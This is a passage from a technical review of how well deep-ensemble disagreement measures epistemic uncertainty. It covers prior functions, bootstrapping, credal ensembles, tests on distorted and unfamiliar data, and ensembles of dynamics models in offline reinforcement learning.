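The one-number problem also shows why a prior function alone usually cannot match the posterior. In the earlier case, where one quantity is measured once and another nine times, the posterior variances have a ratio of 5. Without noise in the labels, only the prior's part of the disagreement remains, which is 0.25 for the first quantity and 0.01 for the second, a ratio of 25. Increasing the scale of the prior multiplies both values by the same factor, so it can't correct the ratio.

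Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this. In linear regression, an ensemble with both ingredients can match the posterior exactly, even if the noise varies between inputs. For an ensemble with prior functions but no label noise, and with the correct average, the expected error in the distribution of the weights is at least

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}.$$

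Here $T$ is the number of examples, $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$, and $\bar\gamma$ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. With two directions whose ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, it is 0.79 nats after 100 examples.

Enlarging the prior can make up for the missing noise if the data cover all directions equally well. After nine measurements of each quantity, however, the prior draws would need ten times the true prior variance, and still more as data accumulate. The prior scale that works best in a test then no longer reflects what anyone believed before seeing the data.

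Prior functions and bootstrapping also helped in a small decision problem. An agent repeatedly chose among four actions whose rewards had different amounts of noise, each time following one member of an infinitely large ensemble. The shortfall in reward was by far the largest for the plain ensemble, smaller with prior functions, and smallest with both. Rewards were linear in the actions' features, so the members of the plain ensemble were identical, and without disagreement the agent had no reason to explore.

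### Who chooses the scale

Anyone using prior functions has to decide how large the random functions should be. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses an ensemble of 100 networks with prior functions to help choose which labels to collect, describes this scale as a control on prior belief, where a higher value means more uncertainty. That description is accurate but leaves open how to choose the value. A prior function with a typical size of 1 would be negligible for house prices in dollars and enormous for interest rates written as decimals.

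An ordinary ensemble has the same problem, but less visibly. As Young showed for linear models, its disagreement has the right size only if the scale of the starting weights happens to match the true prior. A prior function at least makes the assumption explicit and lets engineers change it without disrupting training.

The scale can instead be learned from data, but only if the data carry information about it. In Young's simulations, a statistical test detected that uncertainty about an output scale fell with more examples in all ten runs where the training data could reveal that scale, and in none of the ten where they could not. The scale must therefore still be chosen by judgment for inputs that the available data give no information about, which is where prior functions matter most.

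In practice, the prior scale may not have to be very precise. On one group of artificial problems, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance depended on the scale but was not very sensitive to it as long as it was roughly right. However, He and colleagues found that the size of their random functions relative to the labels could determine a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar images. Without examples of the unfamiliar images, a developer wouldn't know what size to choose.

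### Whether a random network expresses a belief

The shape of the random functions matters as much as their size. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten-member ensembles on an artificial curve with gaps between clusters of data. With ordinary random networks as priors, the uncertainty between clusters collapsed just as it did in a plain ensemble. These priors were almost straight lines across the range of inputs. A trained network that cancels a straight line at two clusters is likely to cancel it between them too.

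Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the random networks with sums of random waves,

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x+b_i).$$

The phases $b_i$ are uniform and the frequencies $\omega_i$ are normal with standard deviation $1/\ell$. With many waves, the outputs at two inputs a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, so the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the functions vary. With these priors, the ensemble's uncertainty persisted between clusters and grew with distance from the data.

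The artificial curve came from a Gaussian process, which the waves imitate, so this test favored them much as the earlier artificial problems favored random networks. The waves also require choosing a length scale. In exact Bayesian inference with this correlation and a prior variance of 1, a single noiseless example leaves a variance of $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$ at distance $d$. At a distance of 3, the variance is almost 1 if $\ell=1$ but only 0.086 if $\ell=10$. Someone who expects smooth functions and someone who expects rapidly varying ones would therefore draw very different conclusions from the same data, and both could be reasoning correctly.

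This approach also works only if the distance between inputs reflects how similar they are. It does for the position of a robot's arm, but two photographs of the same cat can be far apart because they differ in nearly every pixel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their simple smoothness assumptions may be limiting for high-dimensional inputs.

They found another problem when an agent uses prior functions to estimate future rewards. The agent trains its estimate at the current step to match the immediate reward plus the estimate at the next step, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If each estimate is the sum of a trained network and a prior function $g$, the trained network effectively learns from an altered reward,

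$$\tilde r=r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a),$$

where $s$ and $a$ are the current state and action, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones. Suppose the real reward is 0, the prior function is −0.4 now and 0.7 at the next step, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The network then sees a reward of about 1.1 that doesn't exist. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by training separate networks for the reward and for the uncertainty. On the pole-balancing task, the resulting uncertainty was better at identifying unfamiliar states and more closely correlated with the errors in the estimates, for all the length scales they tried.

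They also tested the approach of Osband and colleagues, with random-network priors and bootstrapped data, in three environments without rewards. The agent explored a maze well with this approach, but there was little benefit for a simulated running animal or in a 50-by-50 grid much like the one in the 2018 tests. The comparison used a different learning algorithm and measured how many places the agent visited, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows the benefit depends on the setting.

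Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method explored at least as well as every alternative in all three environments. However, one design choice weakens the link between its good exploration and accurate uncertainty. Passing on both positive and negative differences between ensemble members preserves the full distribution of estimates, but they got better exploration by passing on only the absolute size of the differences.

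### Cost

Prior functions require little computation compared with the networks they accompany. They need no training, and Dwaracherla and colleagues used a prior with only three small convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. He and colleagues say that their correction adds negligible computation and memory to an ordinary ensemble. The conference reviewer who summarized the reviews of their paper nevertheless listed high computational overhead as a drawback. Both could be right if the reviewer was comparing an ensemble with a single network.

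The number of members is the larger computational burden. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 100 networks in most of their comparisons and found that prior functions had a smaller advantage with ten. A variance estimated from five normally distributed predictions, the usual ensemble size, is typically off by about 70%, compared with 14% for 100 predictions. So even with an ideal prior, five members would give only a rough estimate at any one input. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Osband and colleagues saved computation by letting all members share the layers that process the image, but the members then can't disagree about what those layers fail to detect.

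### Disagreement about which data will matter

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary ensembles because disagreement between random starts mainly reflects the randomness of training. They want members to disagree because the data a system meets in use may differ from its training data, so they train members under different assumptions about future data.

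Each member has a fraction $\delta$ between 0.5 and 1, and in every training batch it learns only from the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss. With five members and batches of 128 images, the members learn from 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images. The last member trains normally, while the first trains on the harder half of each batch, as if future data contained only such examples. Each member minimizes an approximation to its worst average loss over all reweightings of the data that give no example more than $1/\delta$ times its usual weight. The hard examples may come from groups that are rare in the training data but could be common later.

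The ensemble's prediction is a credal set, a range of probability distributions instead of a single one. Within the set, the probability of each class ranges from the lowest to the highest that any member predicts. Wang and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

The credal measure can differ greatly from mutual information. Suppose three members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.5 and a fourth gives it 0.9. The mutual information is 0.072 nats, but the credal measure is $0.693-0.325=0.368$ nats. The credal measure depends only on the extremes, so it would be the same if two or three members gave 0.9, and a single unusual member can have a large influence on it.

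Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the ensembles' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. They used the same score as the earlier tests on unfamiliar images, so guessing gives 50%.

| How the members trained | Scored by mutual information | Scored by credal set |
|---|---|---|
| All on every example | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| On different fractions of the hardest examples | 91.6% | 92.5% |

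Calculating the disagreement differently, without changing the training, gives about half of the total improvement. The new training also raised the accuracy of the average prediction from 95.7% to 96.4%, so some of the remaining improvement may come from better ensemble members.

It is unclear how much the assumed shifts contribute. When Wang and colleagues raised the smallest fraction from 0.5 to 0.9, the score for five-member ensembles stayed between 91.2% and 91.4%. They see this as a sign of robustness. But if the disagreement represented the assumed shifts, one might expect a much milder range of shifts to change the score more. However, the score depends only on the ranking of images, so the size of the disagreement may have changed without affecting it.

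The choice of hard examples seems to matter. With 10% wrong labels in the training data, members that emphasized the hardest examples scored 87.1%, and members that emphasized random ones scored 84.9%. With 20% wrong labels, the scores were 83.6% and 78.9%. This was a demanding test for the method because mislabeled examples also have high losses.

The most realistic test used images of tissue samples. The training images came from three medical centers that used one make of scanner, and the test images came from two centers that used other makes. Wang and colleagues set aside the images with the most uncertain predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. Their method did better than a plain ensemble and an earlier credal ensemble. The earlier credal ensemble's accuracy fell as more images were set aside.

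Like the bootstrap, this training can only reweight examples already in the dataset. In the eleven-point problem, every example on the left has the label 0, whichever ones a member emphasizes. A credal ensemble would therefore probably be almost as certain there as the bootstrapped one, unless its members also had different prior functions.

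## Tests on scarce data, larger models and unfamiliar inputs

Plain deep ensembles had a strong record before anyone tried to correct them, and much of it comes from one comparison. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities.

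One of their scores was the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 images and right about 75 of them, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error, in percentage points, over all the distorted versions of each test set.

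| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, confidence rescaled on held-out images | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout during testing | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Rescaling a network's confidence worked well on undistorted images but much less well as distortion increased. Ensembles performed best on distorted images, and five members gave most of the benefit.

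On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, however, an approximate Bayesian method did better than the ensemble. On advertising data, the ensemble's median calibration error was 10.0 points, compared with 9.7 for a single network. In a test that mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

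All of these scores depend only on the ensemble's average prediction, so they would be just as good if the members agreed with one another but were each less confident.

### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network. To test whether this explained the ensemble's success, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration on moderately or heavily distorted images, which suggested that disagreement among an ensemble's members provided a benefit that a single network lacks.

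Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested that idea more directly. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero when one class has probability 1. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. For the earlier pair of members at 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.5, of which 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.32 is disagreement.

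They trained ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on new or distorted images of the same classes. Disagreement was higher on these images than on the original test images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. For images with equal member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same in both sets. The remaining differences were a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both.

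One possible reason is the way classifiers convert scores to probabilities. With two classes, a network computes a score $z$ and converts it to $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores vary slightly between members, with variance $s^2$, the probabilities have a variance of about $p^2(1-p)^2s^2$, which is $0.0625s^2$ at $p=0.5$ but only about $0.0001s^2$ at $p=0.99$. The same variation in scores therefore produces far more disagreement when the networks predict probabilities near 0.5.

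In a separate test with exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance was higher on unfamiliar data even after the same adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples and advise caution about using ensembles to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Their images were only mildly unfamiliar, since each belonged to a class in the training data, so the result may not extend to completely new kinds of input.

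They also compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network that performed about equally well. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on newly collected ones, about as strongly as the improvements from two equally good ensembles. More broadly, ensembles performed as well on unfamiliar images as one would expect of a single network that matched them on familiar ones.

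This is consistent with the earlier test with doubled filters, because Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks were no better on distorted images, whereas Abe and colleagues compared models of equal quality. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

Abe and colleagues interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a larger model would improve a prediction. They mean this as a criticism. However, their interpretation fits the broad definition of epistemic uncertainty that Jiménez and colleagues use, but not the narrower definition about missing data.

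In their follow-up, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles would improve if their members disagreed more. They trained nearly 600 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalized disagreement. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as 18-layer residual networks.

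They trace the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. If one drops to 0.7 to create disagreement, the other can rise to at most 1, so the average is at most 0.85 and the loss is at least 0.16. Large networks make many such predictions, so creating disagreement can raise their overall loss substantially.

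Penalizing disagreement in large networks often made predictions no worse, and sometimes improved them. This makes it hard to treat the usual amount of disagreement as a measure of how much data is missing. If ensemble members can learn to agree more from the same images and still predict as well, we cannot use the quality of their predictions to determine which amount of disagreement is right.

### Disagreement with little data

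Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the amount of training data, whereas the experiments above changed the test images or the loss. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data, rise with the number of weights, and be higher on unfamiliar inputs.

They first trained ensembles of ten 18-layer residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Disagreement rose as the training set grew to about 1,000 images and fell as it grew further, so the ensembles trained on the fewest images did not disagree the most. With plenty of training data, disagreement was clearly higher for images that the ensemble misclassified, but with very little, it differed little between right and wrong answers.

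Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both the size of the training set and the width of simpler networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on little data, where they expected it to peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. It also appeared when they used dropout instead of an ensemble.

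The hole affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath tested how well disagreement separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. They used the same scoring method as in earlier tests, where guessing gives 0.5. Ensembles of large networks trained on plenty of data did well, but the score fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on plenty. In both cases, the members agreed more about house numbers, which they had never seen, than about the kinds of images they had trained on.

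Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. One possible cause is too few training steps. The CIFAR-10 networks of varying width were trained for 200 passes through the data, so if the batch size was also fixed, a network trained on 500 images took a hundredth as many steps as one trained on 50,000. Members that have hardly begun to learn may give all classes similar probabilities, in which case they can't disagree much, like the earlier pair at 0.6 and 0.4. Training every network for the same number of steps would test this.

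The expectation about network size is also questionable. A model with more weights can fit the data in more ways, but the prior determines how much those fits differ. As width goes to infinity, the exact posterior variance from the section on wide networks approaches a fixed value instead of growing with the number of weights. Larger networks were also somewhat more accurate in these tests. A moderate fall in disagreement could therefore be correct, but low disagreement among large networks trained on very few images is much harder to justify.

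A follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), reports that common models violate the expected trends with data and model size, and argues that the cause is poor approximation of the posterior rather than the mutual-information measure. It proposes adding a term called the conflictual loss when training ensembles, which restored both trends without reducing accuracy or calibration. So a change in training can make disagreement move in the expected direction, but an ensemble can follow both trends and still disagree by the wrong amount.

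### Members that are already averages

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for the effect of network size that starts with an ensemble whose members are ensembles. If the predictions of individual networks have variance $v$, the average predictions of separate groups of $M$ networks have variance $v/M$. With $v=0.02$ and groups of ten, the disagreement between groups is 0.002, although the training data are the same. As the groups grow, this disagreement shrinks toward zero.

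Kirsch showed this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating each network as an ensemble member, then each of 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. Disagreement about photographs of house numbers shrank as the groups grew, and detection of those photographs slowly worsened. The same collapse occurred with random forests, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks.

In this case, the lost disagreement is easy to recover. Mutual information obeys a chain rule:

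$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}.$$

Grouping the networks only moves disagreement from the first term on the right-hand side to the second. The first term then mainly reflects how precisely each group computes its average, which depends on computing power rather than missing data.

The more speculative part of the argument is that a wide network is already an average of many smaller ones. If so, its output shows only the average and hides the disagreement among them. Young's collapse theorem describes a related problem, in which each ensemble member's prediction is already hedged. In support of this idea about wide networks, Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of increasingly wide networks on handwritten digits. As width increased, disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the networks became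 slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, so disagreement can shrink a great deal and still rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one wide network by selecting ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the training digits well. These ten smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as separately trained wide networks. However, the method selects for differences between the subsets, so it would probably produce some disagreement even if the original network did not work as an average. The subsets were also worse than the full network at detecting unfamiliar images when both used total entropy. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

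Another argument uses the neural tangent kernel. Kirsch writes that in the infinite-width limit, all networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. This is false in the standard limit described earlier, where members still disagree away from the data. It is true only in the other limit, where the untrained output shrinks as the network grows. The collapse is therefore not inevitable in theory, because it depends on how one scales the network.

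### Graph networks and smoothing

Disagreement can also be too low in networks of ordinary size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy examined ensembles of graph neural networks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* In their first example, the task is to estimate traffic speeds at places on a road network without a sensor reading and to say how uncertain each estimate is.

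The table compares a five-member ensemble with several alternatives. The constant guess gives every place the same bell curve, fitted to the training speeds. The Gaussian process on the road network assumes that nearby places have similar speeds. The Bayesian network has the same kind of architecture as the ensemble members. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
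|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble estimated speeds better than the constant guess, but its probabilities were much worse. A difference of 1.02 in log-likelihood means the constant guess gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density, on a geometric average. Each member was overconfident, and the members disagreed too little to make up for it. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked where the speed was known, whereas the Gaussian process became less certain farther from the known speeds.

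On six other datasets, including molecules and networks of online workers, ensembles did beat the constant guess, but they improved little on a single neural network. In classification, they raised the probability of the correct labels by less than 1%. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most roughly 14%, compared with roughly 20% in well-known vision experiments. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

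Vieira and colleagues then looked for the source of these gains. They kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its uncertainty with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three regression datasets, the score was nearly the same as for the full ensemble. Averaging had made the predictions slightly more accurate, but disagreement between members had contributed almost nothing to the gains.

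Low disagreement on familiar data could mean that the networks had learned what there was to learn. Vieira and colleagues therefore tested nodes whose neighbors were much more closely connected than those in the training set. On one regression dataset, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%. Together with the road network results, this is fairly strong evidence that the disagreement was too small. Averaging the members' weights generally gave a worse network than a typical member, so the members computed nearly the same function with different weights.

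The proposed explanation is message passing. In each layer, a graph network updates its description of a node by combining it with those of the node's neighbors. Repeating this makes neighboring nodes' predictions similar. One can measure how much the predictions $f$ vary across the links of a graph by their Dirichlet energy,

$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

Suppose every member fits the labeled nodes exactly and the members' average energy is at most $\rho$. Vieira and colleagues prove that the variance between members, added up over all nodes, is at most

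$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy with which any function can fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labeled ones. For example, take three nodes in a row with labels 0 and 2 at the ends. If a member predicts $1+d$ in the middle, its energy is $2+2d^2$. The minimum energy and $\lambda$ are both 2, so if the average energy is 2.5, the variance of the middle prediction can't exceed 0.25. With nine unlabeled nodes between the ends, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.098, and an average energy 0.5 above the minimum allows a total variance of up to about 5.1.

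The bound explains how smoothing can limit disagreement. It also fits the result on the dataset with the largest gain in likelihood, where linked nodes tend to have different labels and a good prediction can't be very smooth. But the bound only sets an upper limit on disagreement. The Bayesian graph network also used message passing and did far better on the road data, and the Gaussian process also assumed smoothness. Part of the explanation must therefore be that separate training runs settle on similar functions, as Vieira and colleagues accept.

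### Forecasting El Niño in a warmer climate

Disagreement performed much better in a test on climate forecasts. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes used simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100 under rising emissions. Each network received three months of ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds, and predicted the Pacific's phase, one of four from La Niña to El Niño, for each of the next 24 months.

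Three ensembles of 100 networks were trained on different periods: 1850 to 1949, 1850 to 2024, and 1850 to 2098. On separate simulations of 1850 to 1949, networks in the ensembles trained on more years disagreed less. On the future climate, forecasts became worse in the first half of the 21st century, and disagreement began to rise around 2040. The rise was larger in the two ensembles that had not trained on the future climate. Disagreement therefore fell with more relevant data and rose on unfamiliar inputs, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

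For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' own uncertainty fell slightly in the warmer climate, even though the forecasts had become worse. Disagreement between members rose in the same forecasts. Abe and colleagues found that on photographs, disagreement added almost no information about unfamiliarity beyond the members' own uncertainty. Here the two moved in opposite directions, so that finding doesn't hold for every kind of data.

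Disagreement still didn't show how much worse a forecast would be. Disagreement grew most for forecasts a few months ahead, but the loss increased more, in relative terms, for forecasts five to ten months ahead. Disagreement also rose by similar amounts for every starting phase, although forecasts that began in La Niña deteriorated most. McAfee and Barnes therefore recommend using disagreement as a sign of a harmful change in the inputs, not as a prediction of the resulting error. They add that it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs. If the same ocean temperatures began to lead to different outcomes, the inputs would still resemble the training data, and nothing would make the members' predictions diverge more.

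### Detection, ranking and magnitude

The climate results show that a measure of uncertainty can work for one purpose and fail for another. Suppose a network makes errors of 1 and 2 on two familiar inputs and 10 and 20 on two unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement is 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, in the same order, it separates the unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones perfectly. But within each pair it is higher for the smaller error, and every value is far smaller than the error itself. Disagreement of 0.01, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 would rank all four errors correctly and still be a hundred times too small.

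Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the three properties separately in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. Their networks predict air pressure and friction over a car's surface, replacing a slow simulation. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate trunk) and 100 estates (whose roofs run to a steep rear). They compared three methods: a five-member ensemble, dropout, and a method that attaches a Gaussian process to a network and also learns the typical size of the remaining errors.

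| Test | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude: true values inside 95% intervals, fastbacks | 68% | 51% | 90% |
| Magnitude after rescaling, fastbacks | 95.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Magnitude after rescaling, estates | 94.7% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Ranking: correlation with error, fastbacks | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Detection of notchbacks (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
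| Detection of estates (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

No method was best on every test, so an engineer who chose one by a single test could easily end up with the wrong method for another purpose. The Gaussian process method gave the most realistic intervals without adjustment and ranked errors best, but the ensemble was clearly the best at detecting estate cars. None of the methods could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks.

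The size of the ensemble's disagreement is especially informative here because the simulations always give the same result for the same car, so all the error comes from the networks. Typical errors on fastbacks were about three times as large as the disagreement implied. A likely reason is that all members share some errors. The Gaussian process method did better mainly because of its learned error size. The part of its standard deviation that depends on distance from the training data made up only about a tenth of the total.

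Tangsali and colleagues corrected the scale of the disagreement using 100 more fastbacks whose true results they knew. They multiplied it by a constant between 2.6 and 3.4, depending on the quantity, which brought the intervals very close to their target. The correction also carried over well to estates, but the error in pressure rose by 35% from fastbacks to estates, while the disagreement about pressure rose by only 11%. A constant chosen on familiar cars can't close that gap, because it multiplies the disagreement by the same factor for both types of car.

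Engineers usually care more about a car's total drag than about the pressure at each point. Treating the errors at different points as independent makes them largely cancel in the total. When Tangsali and colleagues instead calculated drag from each member's complete prediction, the ensemble's uncertainty about drag was 15 to 22 times as large as it was under independence, because a member that predicts too high a value at one point tends to do so at many others. The cars with the most uncertain drag still did not consistently have the largest drag errors.

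## Evidence from learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent that plans with a dynamics model chooses the actions whose predicted next states look best, so it tends to choose actions for which the model is wrong in the optimistic direction. The model's inputs therefore depend on its predictions, whereas an engineer who tests a network on new cars can pick the cars without looking at the network's predictions.

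Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each earn a reward of 0. If the errors in the predicted rewards are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest prediction will have a predicted reward of about 2.5 on average, all of it error. Disagreement protects the agent only if it is high for that plan, which is a stricter requirement than being higher on average for unfamiliar inputs.

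Researchers can also check a model's predictions in a simulator by putting a robot in any state they choose, applying an action and observing the true next state. The usual simulators of walking and running robots are deterministic, so every prediction error comes from the model rather than from randomness in the outcome.

Disagreement matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out its plans. Many offline methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward,

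$$r_{\text{pen}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is too small in some region, the agent will still find that region attractive.

### The PETS ensemble and its successors

An influential design comes from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their method, PETS, works as follows:

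1. Record one trial with random actions.
2. From the $N$ transitions recorded so far, draw $N$ with replacement for each of five networks.
3. Train each network to predict a mean and a variance for the change in state.
4. At each time step, propose many action sequences. For each one, follow 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles. A particle's next state is a random draw from the bell curve that one of the networks predicts.
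5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the state that follows.
6. After the trial, add the new transitions to the data and return to step 2.

In one version, each particle stays with the same network throughout. The spread of particles that share a network then estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' averages estimates epistemic uncertainty. The separation is imperfect with so few particles. With four per network, the variance between averages also includes about a quarter of the variance within a network.

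PETS ranks plans by their average reward over all particles, so it doesn't use the epistemic part of its uncertainty by itself. Chua and colleagues left using disagreement to guide exploration for future work. PETS's high rewards therefore don't show that disagreement tracks error. In Chua and colleagues' comparisons, single networks that predicted a variance earned slightly more reward than ensembles of networks that predicted only a mean, so disagreement wasn't clearly more useful than predicted variance.

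"Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models" also reports a problem with the variance each network predicts. The training loss doesn't control this variance away from the training data, where it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded. The paper's fix was to keep the variance within the range of values it took on the training data. With that limit, a very high total uncertainty at an unfamiliar input can come only from disagreement between the networks.

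*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) describes several later methods that kept the ensemble but used it differently. MBPO trains seven networks and predicts with the five that do best on held-out data. MOPO, an offline method based on MBPO, penalizes the largest variance that any of the seven networks predicts, so its penalty ignores disagreement. MOReL, another offline method, trains four networks and uses the largest distance between any two of their predicted means, a measure of disagreement alone.

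### Resampling while data arrive

PETS retrains only between trials, so it can draw a fresh bootstrap sample before each round of training. An agent that updates its model after every step has to resample a dataset that is still growing. *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* describes such an agent, which resamples using a standard shortcut based on the Poisson distribution.

In an ordinary bootstrap sample of $N$ examples, the probability that a given example appears $k$ times is

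$$\binom{N}{k}\left(\frac1N\right)^k\left(1-\frac1N\right)^{N-k}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

as $N$ grows. The limit is a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and it no longer depends on $N$. When a new transition arrives, the agent can therefore draw a separate count for each member and give the member that many copies. The count is 0 with probability 0.37, 1 with probability 0.37, 2 with probability 0.18 and higher with probability 0.08. On average, 1.8 of five members never see the transition, and all five miss it less than 1% of the time.

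If the agent draws each count only once, a member that misses a rare event never trains on it. In PETS, the same member would probably have the event in its sample after one of the next few trials. The two schemes might therefore produce different amounts of disagreement about rare events, even though their samples have the same distribution at any one time.

*Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the usual reason for resampling, which is that ensemble members differ early in learning and then converge to the true values as their errors shrink. This can happen only if the networks can learn those values.

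### Little evidence on resampling versus initialization

For image classifiers, resampling lowered accuracy, and random seeds accounted for most of the disagreement. It is unclear whether the same is true of dynamics models, because direct comparisons are scarce. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) compares ensembles with and without bootstrapping on a pendulum swing-up task, where their learning curves were similar. This is weak evidence because it covers one task and learning curves show reward, which could be the same for two ensembles even if only one of them disagreed where epistemic uncertainty was high.

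In the same work, an agent that followed one randomly chosen ensemble member through each episode often failed to swing the pendulum up when actions carried a penalty. Too little disagreement didn't seem to be the cause, because the ensemble's variance along the planned paths did not shrink. Adding members didn't solve the problem, since ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each succeeded in only one of five runs with a moderate penalty.

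The proposed explanation is that one member may predict a favorable outcome for the first half of the swing and another for the second half. The spread at each step is then wide enough, but no single member predicts that the whole swing will work. A planner succeeded when it could choose any outcome within the spread at each step. An ensemble can therefore give a usable range for the next state and still be a poor sample of possible dynamics.

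*Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (2022) reports that bootstrapping combined with random initialization often gives too little diversity, and also tries ensembles with a fixed random prior function for each member. Both kinds of ensemble start from random weights, and neither is compared with random initialization alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Researchers could easily test this effect in a simulator by training two ensembles with a different seed for each member, one on the full dataset and the other on resampled data, and comparing each ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors.

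### Comparing penalties with true errors

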